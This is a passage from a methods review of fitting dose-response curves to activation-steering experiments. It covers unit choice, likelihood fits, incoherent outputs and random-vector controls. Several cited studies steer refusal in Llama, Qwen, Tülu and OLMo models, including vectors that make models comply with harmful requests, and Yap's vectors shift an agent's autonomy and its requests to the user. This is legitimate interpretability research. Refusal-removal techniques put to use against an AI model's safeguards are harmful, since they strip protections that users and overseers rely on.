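But the average can hide prompts that move in opposite directions. Tan and colleagues found that, for several behaviours, steering pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Suppose 60% of prompts gain 2 units of log-odds per unit of dose and 40% lose 3. The average slope is zero, so the plot looks as if the vector had no effect. For this reason, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also reports the share of prompts that steering moved the wrong way.

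A slope is enough to measure a model's sensitivity to small doses when the vectors being compared share a unit and a dose range. It can't replace EC50 and Emax because, as Pinto points out, a slope over multipliers up to 1.5 doesn't separate a change in the attainable effect from a change in the dose needed for it. In the validity-decay table, the three curves are within 7% of one another at dose 3, so a sweep that stopped there would give them nearly equal slopes. At dose 40, however, the highest is more than eight times the lowest.

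Rank correlation preserves even less information about a curve's shape. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, tested interventions on small sets of internal components at ten doses and scored each curve by Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 whenever every larger dose gives a larger response. All 48 curves for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B scored 1, but none of the interventions came close enough to the target response at the standard dose to pass Zhang's test. A rising straight line, a curve approaching a ceiling and a curve that keeps getting steeper would all score 1.

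### Collapse, jumps and flat lines

Sweeps that continue to high doses often end in collapse. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, as it worked as an agent in 50 scenarios. It could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The table shows the average number of calls per scenario when the autonomy vector was added at layer 22.

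| Multiplier | Requests to the user | Other tool calls | Scenarios with no calls at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The other tool calls rise, peak around multipliers 2 and 3, and vanish by 5, a pattern Yap calls an inverted U. In the same runs, requests to the user rise slightly at multiplier 1, then drop to almost nothing and stay there. At multipliers 5 and 10 the model makes no calls of any kind, so an analyst who fitted only the requests could mistake the model's breakdown for a well-measured maximum effect, like that of a drug.

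Yap sorts the five vectors into three groups. Deference, like autonomy, gives an inverted U. Persistence and risk calibration give what Yap calls pure suppression, where the model asks the user less often but does no more on its own. The tool-use vector goes through what Yap calls a "phase transition". At multiplier 2, 58% of scenarios had no tool calls, up from 38% without steering. At multiplier 3, the share fell to 26%, and the model searched the web compulsively.

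This last group is the least certain, because it rests on three doses and the curve's shape depends on the readout. The average number of calls other than requests to the user rises faster at each step, from 0.30 at baseline to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00. Yap's plot shows Cohen's d, the difference from baseline divided by the spread between scenarios, which rises from 0.32 to 0.63 and then falls to 0.39. It falls at multiplier 3 because the spread grows even faster than the average.

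Models can also differ when the recipe for the vector stays the same. In *Same recipe, different curves*, the blogger bamdad used steerbench to steer three models toward formal language, again measuring doses as shares of the activation's length. In Qwen2.5-7B, formality peaked at a dose of about 0.04 to 0.055, then fell as the text degenerated. In Llama-3.1-8B, it kept rising up to 0.197, the last dose with coherent text. Bamdad attributes the difference to architecture, but one vector in each model is weak evidence for that. The falling part of the Qwen curve lies beyond the coherence limit. With those doses removed, both curves rise until the data end, and neither has a plateau.

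Mistral-7B gave a flat formality curve because the steering vector was bad, so the curve doesn't show that the model had a low ceiling. The unsteered model already scored 4.83 on a scale that ends at 5, which left positive doses almost no room to raise the score, but negative doses barely changed it either. When bamdad extracted the vector again from different subsets of the data, the new versions sometimes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with cosine similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). A sentiment vector for the same model was stable, at 0.95, and did change the output.

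Some responses jump between neighboring doses. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered GPT-2 from aggression toward calm at every layer, using five strengths from 0.005 to 0.05 times the activation's length. Between 0.01 and 0.02, a separate classifier's probability of anger dropped from 0.945 to 0.041, and its probability of joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. The model always chose the most likely next token, so a slight change in probabilities could have switched the whole continuation without any abrupt change inside the model. Kuang, Ismail and colleagues, in *Cognitive Behavior Modeling via Activation Steering*, use closely spaced doses to look for such tipping points. If the only doses near a jump are the two on either side of it, a fit can show that the curve is steep, but not how steep.

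### The sweeps side by side

The table sorts these sweeps by the shape of their curves. "Length" means the length of the activation.

| Sweep | Model and layer | Doses | Readout | Shape | Plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Steering Works* | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20; Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 14 | Raw factor, both signs | Log-odds between two fixed answers | Straight, then bending, then flat | Yes, with reduced utility |
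| *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* | 14 models, layer chosen for each theme | −0.20 to 0.20 of length | Average rating, 1 to 5 | Nearly straight | No |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, layer 13; Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, layer 21 | Multipliers −1.5 to 1.5 | Average logit difference | Summarised as a slope | Not tested |
| *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | Llama-2-7B-Chat, layer 13 | Multipliers −1.5 to 1.5 | Average logit difference | Summarised as a slope | Not tested |
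| Zhang, refusal | Qwen3-1.7B, up to eight components | Ten doses | Score for refusal words | Always rising | Not tested |
| Yap, autonomy | Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, layer 22 | Multipliers 1 to 10 | Tool calls other than requests | Rise, then collapse | No |
| Yap, tool use | Same model, layer 21 | Multipliers 1 to 3 | Tool calls other than requests | Accelerating count; Cohen's d turns over | No |
| Yap, persistence and risk | Same model, layers 23 and 21 | Multipliers 1 to 3 | Requests and other tool calls | Pure suppression | No |
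| bamdad, Qwen2.5-7B | One layer | Shares of length, peak near 0.05 | Formality score | Rise, then reversal | No |
| bamdad, Llama-3.1-8B | One layer | Up to 0.197 of length with coherent text | Formality score | Rise until coherence fails | No |
| bamdad, Mistral-7B | One layer | Shares of length, both signs | Formality score | Flat, from an unstable vector | No rise to level off |
| Jeong, GPT-2 | Every layer | 0.005 to 0.05 of length | Classifier's probability of an emotion | Abrupt change | Not established |

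### When a saturating model is a fair description

A Hill or Emax curve is a fair description if the response rises to some level and stays there over several further doses while the text remains coherent. None of the sweeps in the table clearly meets this standard. Coherence needs a separate measure, taken from the same outputs, because a count of unwanted behaviour also falls to zero when the model stops working, as with Yap's count of requests to the user.

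The height of the plateau also matters. A plateau at 100% may reflect only the limit of the scale, so the log-odds are worth plotting too. A plateau well short of the scale's limits might reflect a property of the vector or the model, but the researcher first has to check that extracting the vector again gives nearly the same direction and that most prompts respond alike. If half of the prompts rise to 95% and the other half stay at 5%, the average levels off at 50%, even though no prompt is close to that level.

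In many sweeps, the text will become incoherent before the curve levels off. For these, it is safer to report the slope at small doses and the largest effect measured with coherent text, each with its dose range, than to report Emax and EC50.

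## How is a saturating curve fitted to steering data, and when does the fit fail?

Fitting a Hill or Emax curve to a steering sweep takes a few lines of code, and the software usually returns an Emax and an EC50 even when the data don't determine them. Most of the work is choosing what to measure, and at which doses, before fitting the curve.

### Choosing the readout and the dose unit

The fitting method depends on the type of measurement. If each output either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the data at each dose are a count, such as 80 refusals in 200 answers. For yes/no data, UCLA's research computing office, OARC, suggests logistic or probit regression, which model the probability of a "yes". It suggests the four-parameter logistic for continuous measurements, which in steering include log-odds and average ratings.

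A yes/no readout needs a scorer, and scoring errors change the measured ceiling. In *Present but Rescaled*, the first version of the study of chat and agent settings, Pinto (2026) checked an automatic refusal scorer against blind human labels and found that they agreed 83.8% of the time. If such a scorer erred equally often in both directions, a behaviour that really rose from 0% to 100% would appear to rise from 16% to 84%, and a perfect fit would give an Emax of 68 points instead of 100.

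The dose can be a raw coefficient or a fraction of the activation's length. Readers can convert between the two if a paper reports the coefficient, the length of the steering vector and the typical length of an activation at the steered layer.

### Placing the doses

A pilot sweep with few prompts and widely spaced doses shows roughly where the response changes. Pinto ran such pilots in chat, where outputs take little compute, then built the full grid around the transition so that it would meet the rule of five doses over a fourfold range in both settings. The grids in the study's first version had clustered just below saturation, sometimes with two doses only about 10% apart, so they could not be used to locate a midpoint.

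A grid can have enough doses and still give almost no information about the midpoint. Pinto re-examined an older chat sweep of a vector that removes refusal from Llama-3.1-8B. The response was 72% at dose 4 and zero at doses 8, 12, 16 and 32. The doses span a factor of eight, but four of them measure the same floor, so the data only place the drop between 4 and 8.

The doses needed to see the plateau depend on the curve's steepness, n. A Hill curve reaches 90% of Emax at 9 times EC50 when n is 1, 3 times when n is 2, and 1.7 times when n is 4. If the pilot estimate of EC50 is near 8 and the curve looks fairly steep, a reasonable grid is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16 and 32, provided the text is still coherent at 32.

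An adaptive search for the midpoint, which raises the dose after a miss and lowers it after a hit, would need fewer measurements. Perception researchers use such searches to find the weakest stimulus a person can detect. But *Psychophysics with children* found in simulations that when participants sometimes stopped paying attention, fitting a curve to the answers afterwards gave less biased thresholds than the estimates from the searches themselves. A search that stays near the midpoint also provides little information about the ceiling.

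### Fitting by likelihood

Suppose that k of the N outputs at dose D show the behaviour, and that the curve gives this a probability of E(D). The log-likelihood of the whole sweep is

$$\ln L = \sum_i \Big[k_i \ln E(D_i) + (N_i - k_i)\ln\big(1 - E(D_i)\big)\Big]$$

and the fit consists of the parameters that make it largest. Unlike ordinary least squares, this takes account of how precise each point is. With 200 outputs, the standard error of a percentage is 3.5 points near 50% but only 0.7 points near 1%. A dose with two usable outputs counts as two outputs.

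The search needs starting values. UCLA OARC uses the smallest and largest responses for the bottom and top, the median dose for the midpoint, and 1 for the slope. Trying several starting points is worthwhile because different ones can lead to different fits, or to none. An, Landis and colleagues (2019) show in *dr4pl* that the widely used R package drc failed to converge on four real drug data sets. The error kept shrinking as the midpoint moved toward zero or toward infinity, so no best fit existed.

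All four data sets had strong outliers, and two also had too few points above the midpoint, which An and colleagues call a support problem. This problem is common when a drug stops dissolving at high concentrations, so the dose can't be raised far enough for the response to level off. Steering sweeps have the same problem because the coherence limit caps the steering strength.

Software can avoid such failures by restricting the parameters. *Uncertainty quantification in ToxCast high throughput screening* describes the limits that ToxCast, a chemical-screening programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, set for its Hill fits. The top could be at most 1.2 times the largest measured response, the midpoint at most about three times the highest dose, and the Hill coefficient between 0.3 and 8. Such limits guarantee an answer, but an estimate exactly on a limit is a sign that the data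 did not determine it.

### Ceilings that the data cannot tell apart

The fit may also converge but return a ceiling that the data barely constrain. The table gives the responses, in percent, for three invented curves with a baseline of zero.

| Dose | Emax 90, EC50 10, n = 1 | Emax 72, EC50 7, n = 1 | Emax 55, EC50 4, n = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
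| 4 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 27.5 |
| 8 | 40.0 | 38.4 | 38.3 |
| 16 | 55.4 | 50.1 | 46.2 |
| 32 | 68.6 | 59.1 | 50.8 |

Up to dose 8, the curves with ceilings of 90 and 72 differ by at most 1.6 points, while 200 prompts give a standard error near 3 points. Raising the Hill coefficient n from 1 to 1.2 brings a curve with a ceiling of 55 within 1.8 points of the same data. If the measured percentages fell exactly on the curve with a ceiling of 90, the log-likelihood would be about 0.3 lower for a ceiling of 72 and 0.5 lower for a ceiling of 55. A standard 95% interval would include all three ceilings, because it covers every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.9 of the maximum.

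If one of the two Emax curves were true, an analyst with doses 1, 2, 4 and 8 and 200 prompts would pick the wrong one about 35% of the time. Reducing that error rate to 5% would require nearly 4,000 prompts at the same four doses, or the original 200 prompts with doses 16 and 32 added. These estimates assume the answers are independent. Adding the higher doses is therefore far more useful than adding prompts, but the model may no longer write coherent text at those doses.

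ToxCast's limit on the top of the curve would make the Emax estimates worse in this example. The largest response at dose 8 is 40%, so Emax could not exceed 48%, which is below all three true ceilings.

Steepness can be just as uncertain when the ceiling is clear. UCLA OARC fits 14 measurements at doses from 0.1 to 1,000 and gets a midpoint of 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.01. The estimated Hill coefficient is 12.4, with a standard error of 11.8 and an interval from −14 to 39. This interval is wide because the whole rise falls between neighbouring doses, so almost any steep curve fits.

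To expose these problems, one can fix Emax at a series of values, refit the other parameters each time, and report the range of Emax values whose log-likelihood is within 1.9 of the maximum. If that range runs from 50 to 100, the sweep has measured a response at low doses but has not determined the ceiling.

### Resampling the prompts

Pinto's models always chose the most likely next token, so a second run on the same prompts would give the same outputs. The uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. The bootstrap estimates it by drawing 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve. Each drawn prompt must bring its answers at all doses. This is repeated many times (10,000 in Pinto's case), and the interval spans the middle 95% of the estimates.

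Even this interval can be too narrow. Pinto weighted each dose by its bootstrap standard deviation, calculated once, instead of using a binomial likelihood. A simulation showed that the interval for Llama's shift between chat and agent was slightly too narrow. Recalculating the weights in every resample widened it from 0.777–1.273 to 0.760–1.295. The change is small, but the same weighting caused serious problems in one OLMo sweep.

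### Comparing rival curves

A Hill fit has to compete with other curves, at least a straight line, a logistic in dose, and a Hill curve that eventually declines. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) allows for their different numbers of parameters:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here k is the number of free parameters, and a lower AIC is better. A straight line and a logistic with limits at 0% and 100% each have two parameters, while the Hill curve has four. According to *The ToxCast pipeline*, the programme now fits ten curves to every chemical, in both the rising and the falling direction, and keeps the one with the lowest AIC, or the simpler one if two curves tie.

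Toxicologists already have a curve for responses that rise and then collapse, which they call gain-loss. *Confirmation of high-throughput screening data and novel mechanistic insights into VDR-xenobiotic interactions* describes it as a product of two Hill functions with a shared top. With a baseline, it reads

$$E = E_0 + E_{max}\,\frac{D^n}{EC_{50}^n + D^n}\cdot\frac{L^q}{L^q + D^q}$$

where L is the dose at which the decline has removed half of the effect and q is the steepness of the decline. The two extra parameters let a single odd point at the top of a sweep pass for a decline. ToxCast therefore requires the doses for half of the gain and half of the loss to be at least 1.5 powers of ten apart, a factor of about 32. Steering windows are often much narrower. Yap's count of tool calls peaked around multipliers 2 and 3 and was zero by 5, so ToxCast's rule would exclude a decline that was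 plainly there. Steering researchers would need a looser rule, and several doses on the falling side to support it.

The Hill curve and the logistic in dose are hard to separate near the midpoint. Belgacem's rule matches a Hill curve with n = 4 and an EC50 of 8 to a logistic with a slope of 0.5. At doses 6 and 10, the Hill curve gives 24% and 71%, and the logistic gives 27% and 73%. The curves differ more in relative terms at the ends. At dose 2, the Hill curve gives 0.4% and the logistic 4.7%, and at dose 16 they give 94% and 98%. A free baseline and ceiling can absorb part of that difference, so good measurements are needed at both ends to tell the curves apart.

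The estimated shift between chat and agent also depends on the choice of curve, varying by up to a factor of three when Pinto refitted the data with different curve shapes. AIC comparisons can be unstable too. Pinto used AIC to test whether Qwen2.5-7B's agent curve for refusal removal was its chat curve moved sideways or stretched vertically. AIC favored the sideways model by 24.8 with seven doses, but by only 0.2 with one dose removed.

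A useful second test is to predict the response at held-out doses, especially at the top of the sweep. Fitting the curve to all the lower doses and predicting the response at the highest dose where the output is still coherent tests the ceiling directly. In the table above, the three curves fitted up to dose 8 predict 55%, 50% and 46% at dose 16.

### What to do with incoherent outputs

At high doses, some outputs are gibberish. An analyst can drop them, count them as failures, or model them as a separate outcome, and this decision can change the fitted ceiling more than the choice of curve does.

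| Dose | Coherent outputs | Behaviour among coherent outputs | Behaviour among all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 94% | 70% | 66% |
| 16 | 60% | 88% | 53% |
| 32 | 10% | 94% | 9% |

Dropping incoherent outputs gives a curve that approaches a ceiling in the mid-90s. But with 200 prompts, the last point is based on only 20 outputs, and the prompts that produced them may be unusual. For example, they might be the ones on which the vector has the least effect of any kind.

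Counting incoherent outputs as failures gives a curve that peaks at 66% and then collapses, so it has no ceiling to estimate. If the sweep stopped at dose 16, a Hill fit would level off near 60%, and an analyst might mistake that for the vector's maximum effect. The problem reverses for a vector meant to remove a behaviour, because gibberish then counts as a success.

Modelling coherence separately means fitting one curve to the share of outputs that are coherent and another to how often those outputs show the behaviour. The first curve gives the dose at which the share of coherent outputs has halved, and the second gives the maximum rate of the behaviour among coherent outputs. Multiplying the curves gives the share of all outputs that are coherent and show the behaviour, which is the more relevant number for deployment.

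Toxicologists face the same choice when animals die during a test. *Using Zebrafish to Screen Developmental Toxicity of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* excluded dead larvae from the defect scores and recorded death as a separate outcome. If five of six larvae survive and two of the survivors have swelling, the score is 40%. Counting the dead larva as free of swelling would give 33%.

### Lapses in perception experiments

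Perception researchers have long fitted curves with ceilings below 100%. A person who watches for flashes of light will miss a few bright ones through inattention. The researchers allow for this with a lapse rate λ:

$$P(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(x)$$

F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, x is stimulus strength, and γ is the rate of "yes" answers without a stimulus. The ceiling is 1 − λ. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* fits such a curve to rats' choices using plain stimulus strength, a binomial likelihood and bootstrap intervals, which is very close to what a steering fit needs.

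Leaving out the lapse rate, λ, can distort the rest of the curve. Suppose a curve with a ceiling of 100% gives a miss at some high dose a probability of 1 in 10,000. A single miss there lowers the log-likelihood by 9.2, and fitting will flatten the whole curve to make the miss less improbable. With a lapse rate of 2%, the same miss lowers the log-likelihood by only 3.9. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* leaves λ free between 0 and 0.1 for this reason. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, an eyesight study that treats lapses as a nuisance, limits λ to 0.01.

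A tight limit on the lapse rate makes sense for occasional inattention, but not when the experimenter wants to measure the ceiling. In *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin*, some children could barely do the task even with the largest differences in pitch. The researchers therefore let the lapse rate go as high as about 60% and interpreted it as a limit on performance. In most cases where the estimated rate was 50–60%, the data did not differ from chance, and they fitted no curve. The same approach is appropriate for a steering vector that barely changes the behaviour.

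*Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors at the asymptote as lapses, because errors on the easiest stimulus tested may just mean that the stimulus was not easy enough. Likewise, the response at the highest steering dose is not a ceiling if the curve is still rising there.

A constant lapse rate can represent scoring errors, or prompts on which the vector never works. It can't represent incoherence, which increases with dose.

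### Random directions as controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour, whatever the vector's direction. To check for this, Pinto took at least five random vectors for each combination of model and behaviour, scaled them to the steering vector's length, and added them at the same layer and doses, for the same prompts. The steering vector passed at a given dose only if its effect exceeded the largest random-vector effect.

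Five random vectors are a fairly weak test at a single dose. If the steering vector were just another random direction, it would have the largest effect of the six one time in six. Lowering that chance to one in twenty takes 19 random vectors.

A random vector may also do less damage than a steering vector of the same length, because it may barely affect anything the model uses. The first version of Pinto's study therefore added a control matched by damage, a wordiness vector scaled until it worsened the model's predictions about as much as the refusal vector did. The wordiness vector lowered refusal by 6.9 points in chat and raised it by 0.6 points in the agent setting, compared with drops of tens of points for the refusal vector.

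Another option is to subtract the average effect of the random vectors from the curve before fitting, but this adds noise and can move the midpoint. For a vector that removes refusal from OLMo-2-7B, the correction changed the shift between chat and agent from −5.5 to −8.3. It left the sign and status of the result unchanged in five of the eight combinations. Pinto kept the uncorrected fits and used the random vectors only as a check.

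### The OLMo curve that turned over

One of Pinto's eight combinations shows several of these problems at once. The vector was meant to make OLMo-2-7B refuse harmless requests. In the agent setting, the response climbed to 99.5% at dose 30, then fell at dose 43. At that dose, none of the 200 chat outputs and only two of the agent outputs were coherent.

Pinto's analysis dropped incoherent outputs before fitting. This removed dose 43 from the chat data but left it in the agent data as a point based on two outputs. The software could not calculate a standard deviation for that point and substituted the smallest value it allowed, which gave the least certain point the greatest weight. The curve fitted to the agent data flipped from rising to falling.

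The fitted agent curve descends, so its midpoint is at the dose where the response falls. Subtracting the chat midpoint from the agent midpoint gave a shift of +20.4, as if the agent needed a much larger dose. Reading the crossing directly from the measured points gives −3.6, so the agent responded at a slightly lower dose. A binomial likelihood would have counted the last agent point as two outputs, probably too few to make the fitted curve descend.

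Pinto caught the error by fitting coherence as a separate outcome and comparing its midpoint with the behaviour's midpoint. The combination stayed in the figures, but Pinto drew no conclusions from it. A further check confirmed that the six combinations behind the main results used the same doses in both settings and still met the dose-grid rule after scoring. Every dose in those six combinations had at least 26 scored outputs.

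Fits flip easily because the four-parameter logistic can describe every curve in two ways. Swapping the top and bottom and reversing the sign of the slope changes the parameters but not the curve. Lavelle, Zhu and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Large-scale AI-Ready Data for Anti-Cancer Drug Response Modeling*, where they fitted curves to about 5.5 million experiments. Cell survival normally falls as the dose rises, so when a fit came out rising, they refitted it with looser limits and kept the new fit only if its R² was higher.

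That check is weaker than it sounds because the looser limits still allow the original curve, written with its other set of parameters, so the best refit can never have a lower R². The check does keep real increases in survival in the data set. Lavelle and colleagues also provide results from a strict version that forbids inverted curves. The strict version is the better default for steering, because a vector that raises a behaviour at low doses and seems to suppress it at high ones has usually broken the model. If the decline happens while the text is still coherent, a gain-loss curve can describe it without treating the fall as the midpoint.

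### Plain dose or log dose in Pinto's fits

Pinto calls the fitted curve a four-parameter logistic but gives no formula, so it could be a Hill curve or a logistic in dose. The results for Llama-3.1-8B point to a logistic in dose. Between chat and agent, the dose for a 10% response shifted by 1.247, the dose for 50% by 1.013, and the dose for 90% by 0.779. These shifts are evenly spaced, 0.234 apart, as expected for a logistic in dose.

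A logistic in plain dose produces that pattern automatically. If m is the midpoint and a is the slope, the dose for a fraction q of the full rise is

$$D_q = m + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The log-odds are −2.2 at 10%, zero at 50% and 2.2 at 90%, so the three doses are evenly spaced in each setting, and so are the three differences in dose between settings. On a Hill curve, the 90% dose divided by EC50 equals EC50 divided by the 10% dose. With these equal ratios, the differences between settings would be evenly spaced only by coincidence.

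Pinto's midpoints are therefore probably not EC50s in the Hill sense. An EC50 is the dose at which the response is halfway between the unsteered response and the ceiling, whereas the midpoint of a logistic in dose is halfway between the ceiling and a lower limit that the curve approaches only at large negative doses. For a logistic with slope a that runs from 0% to 100%, the two doses are nearly equal if the unsteered rate is 1%. If the unsteered rate is 10%, the midpoint is 2.2/a and the half-maximal dose is 2.4/a. If it is 50%, the midpoint is at dose zero and the half-maximal dose is 1.1/a.

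## Can half-maximal doses be compared across directions, layers and models?

Half-maximal doses compare fairly well between directions at one layer of one model, provided the unit is right, and between two settings for the same vector. Comparisons between layers are weaker, and no unit tested so far supports comparisons between models. For example, Pinto's midpoints for the chat setting run from 4.8 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2,320 for Gemma-3-12B. Much of that gap comes from the size of the two models' activations, which sets the scale of the dose axis, so it doesn't mean the Llama vector is 479 times as potent.

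### Units of dose

Suppose a difference-of-means vector has a length of 5, and the activations at its layer have a typical length of 50. Adding the vector with a coefficient of 2 moves every activation by a distance of 10. This dose can be reported as a raw coefficient of 2, a displacement of 10, or 0.2 of the typical activation length. If the experimenter had first rescaled the vector to length 1, the coefficient for the same dose would have been 10, equal to the displacement.

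These three numbers describe the same push, but not its effect on later layers. Those layers process the added vector together with the rest of the prompt, so an equal push can move their activations by different amounts in different prompts, and this delivered displacement has to be measured.

### Directions at one layer

The clearest evidence on raw coefficients comes from Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*. They built refusal vectors from several safety datasets and tested them on Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two models trained from the same base. They rescaled every vector to length 1 and applied it at the input of layer 16, subtracting it on harmful requests to make the model comply and adding it on harmless requests to make the model refuse.

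For each prompt, they looked for the lowest dose that flipped the answer without ruining the text. The median of these flip doses is closely related to the half-maximal dose. If prompts stay flipped at higher doses, the median is the dose at which half of the prompts that ever flip have flipped.

To express a flip dose as a raw coefficient c, Bodin and colleagues use

$$c = \frac{\alpha s}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

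where α is the dose on their nominal scale, s converts that scale to displacement (1.360 for Tülu and 1.140 for Llama), and ‖v‖ is the vector's length before rescaling. The table applies this to five vectors in Tülu, tested on harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench.

| Dataset behind the vector | Length | Median flip dose, as displacement | Median flip dose, as raw coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
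| WildJailbreak | 5.90 | 6.8 | 1.15 |
| HH-RLHF | 5.12 | 6.8 | 1.33 |
| WildGuardMix | 4.79 | 6.8 | 1.42 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.40 | 8.2 | 2.40 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 2.83 | 6.8 | 2.40 |

The WildJailbreak and Do-Not-Answer vectors need the same displacement, but the WildJailbreak vector looks twice as potent in raw coefficients only because it is longer. A vector's length is the distance between the average refusal activation and the average compliance activation, so it depends on how different the two groups of examples were. The PKU-SafeRLHF and Do-Not-Answer vectors have the same raw coefficient, 2.40, but need different displacements. That difference may be real, but flip doses come in whole nominal steps, and the gap between 6.8 and 8.2 is a single step.

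Like every half-maximal dose, the median flip dose does not reflect the ceiling. For Llama, one vector came from the 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers that scored highest on Min-K%++, a test of whether a text was in a model's training data. This vector flipped 29% of the harmful requests that the model had refused, while a vector from the whole pool of examples flipped 92%. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, the median flip dose was 6 on the nominal scale for the first vector and 6.5 for the second. The much weaker vector looks slightly more potent because the median leaves out prompts that never flip.

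A wider gap between the positive and negative examples gives a longer vector, but that vector does not necessarily steer better. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 and found a correlation of −0.045, across 50 behaviours, between the size of this gap and the average trait score of the steered answers.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks. They don't make clear whether "separation" means a distance between activations or a difference in trait scores. They also added the vectors without rescaling them, at coefficients from 1 to 20, and trait scores rose at first and then fell. With a longer vector, scores would start to rise and start to fall at lower coefficients, and these two effects could cancel out in an average.

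Half-maximal doses can rank directions at one layer if the dose is a displacement, the experimenter steers the same token positions for each direction, and the ceilings are similar. When the ceilings differ, as with directions A and B in the first section, it is fairer to compare the doses needed to reach a fixed response. Half-maximal doses also depend on the baseline, but this doesn't favour either direction when both are tested with the same model, prompts and readout, because they then start from the same baseline.

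### Turning and lengthening an activation

Even the displacement mixes two effects, because adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separate them. Let r be the activation's length, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the activation and the steering direction before steering. (At right angles the cosine is 0.) Steering at displacement α adds α to the part of the activation that lies along the steering direction, which starts at rc. The part at right angles to it stays at r√(1 − c²). As a share of the activation's length, the displacement that brings the cosine to a target γ is therefore

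$$\frac{\alpha}{r} = \gamma\,\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{1-\gamma^2}} \;-\; c$$

The table works this out for an activation that starts at right angles to the steering direction.

| Target cosine | Dose as share of length | Angle turned | New length, as multiple of old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 6° | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 17° | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 30° | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 44° | 1.40 |

At small doses, steering does little except turn the activation, by an angle nearly proportional to the dose. At larger doses, each further unit turns the activation less and lengthens it more. The dose needed to reach a given angle also depends on the starting angle. To reach a cosine of 0.5 with the steering vector, an activation that starts at −0.2 needs a dose of 0.77 times its length, while one that starts at +0.2 needs only 0.37 times its length. Two vectors that displace the same activations by equal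 amounts can therefore turn them to quite different angles.

The behaviour seems to depend mostly on the angle. Across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from the activations. The classifiers did almost as well when every activation had the same length, and barely better than chance when given only the length.

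The length of an activation affects text quality more than task scores. In another experiment, they turned every activation to a cosine of 0.7 and compared its original length with one 20% greater. The extra length lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, but changed task scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Angle may therefore be the better unit for a half-maximal dose, but it wouldn't be enough to locate the coherence limit, which also depends on length.

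Stating a dose as a share of activation length has a further problem, because lengths vary within a layer. At the last prompt token, the standard deviation of length was 6% to 9% of the average in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma-2-9B-it. A dose of 0.1 times the average length is therefore between 0.09 and 0.11 times the activation's own length for most Llama or Qwen prompts. In Gemma, it is 0.07 times the activation's own length at one standard deviation above the average and 0.21 times at one standard deviation below.

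The choice of tokens matters even more. Pooling all prompt tokens raised the spread to between 100% and 479% of the average, largely because the first token's activation is often far longer than the rest. A paper that gives doses as fractions of activation length needs to state which tokens the average covers.

### Layers and token positions

Activations generally get longer from layer to layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose the typical length is 20 at an early layer and 100 at a late one. If a vector at each layer has its half-maximal effect at a dose of 0.2 of that length, the half-maximal displacements would be 4 and 20, and the early vector would look five times as potent when doses are measured as displacements.

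The growth also differs between models, even closely related ones. The scale factors in *Genesis Steering* are ratios of typical activation lengths three layers apart. Over those layers, the typical length grew by 36% in Tülu and by 14% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) deals with this by defining a separate unit for each layer. This centroid unit is half the distance between the average activations of two groups of statements, such as agreeable and disagreeable ones. A dose of 1 moves an activation from the midpoint between the groups to the centre of one of them, and adding the full difference of means is a dose of 2. The unit scales with the activations if the distance between the groups grows in the same proportion. But it has the same problem as raw coefficients, because a layer where the groups are farther apart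 has a larger unit and so appears to need a smaller dose.

With this scale, they increased the dose in whole steps at every layer of 14 models until the text lost its fluency, then compared the strongest personality shift that each layer produced. The peak was usually near the middle layers. This comparison measures efficacy within the coherence limit. It is more trustworthy than a comparison of potency because taking the best result over all doses makes it nearly independent of the dose unit, but it doesn't show which layer needs the smallest dose.

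Their sweeps would not support half-maximal doses in any case. In 89% of the response curves, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation between no steering and the best dose. If a response rises in a straight line until the text becomes incoherent, it reaches half of its largest effect at half of the last usable dose, so the half-maximal dose would add no information beyond the coherence limit.

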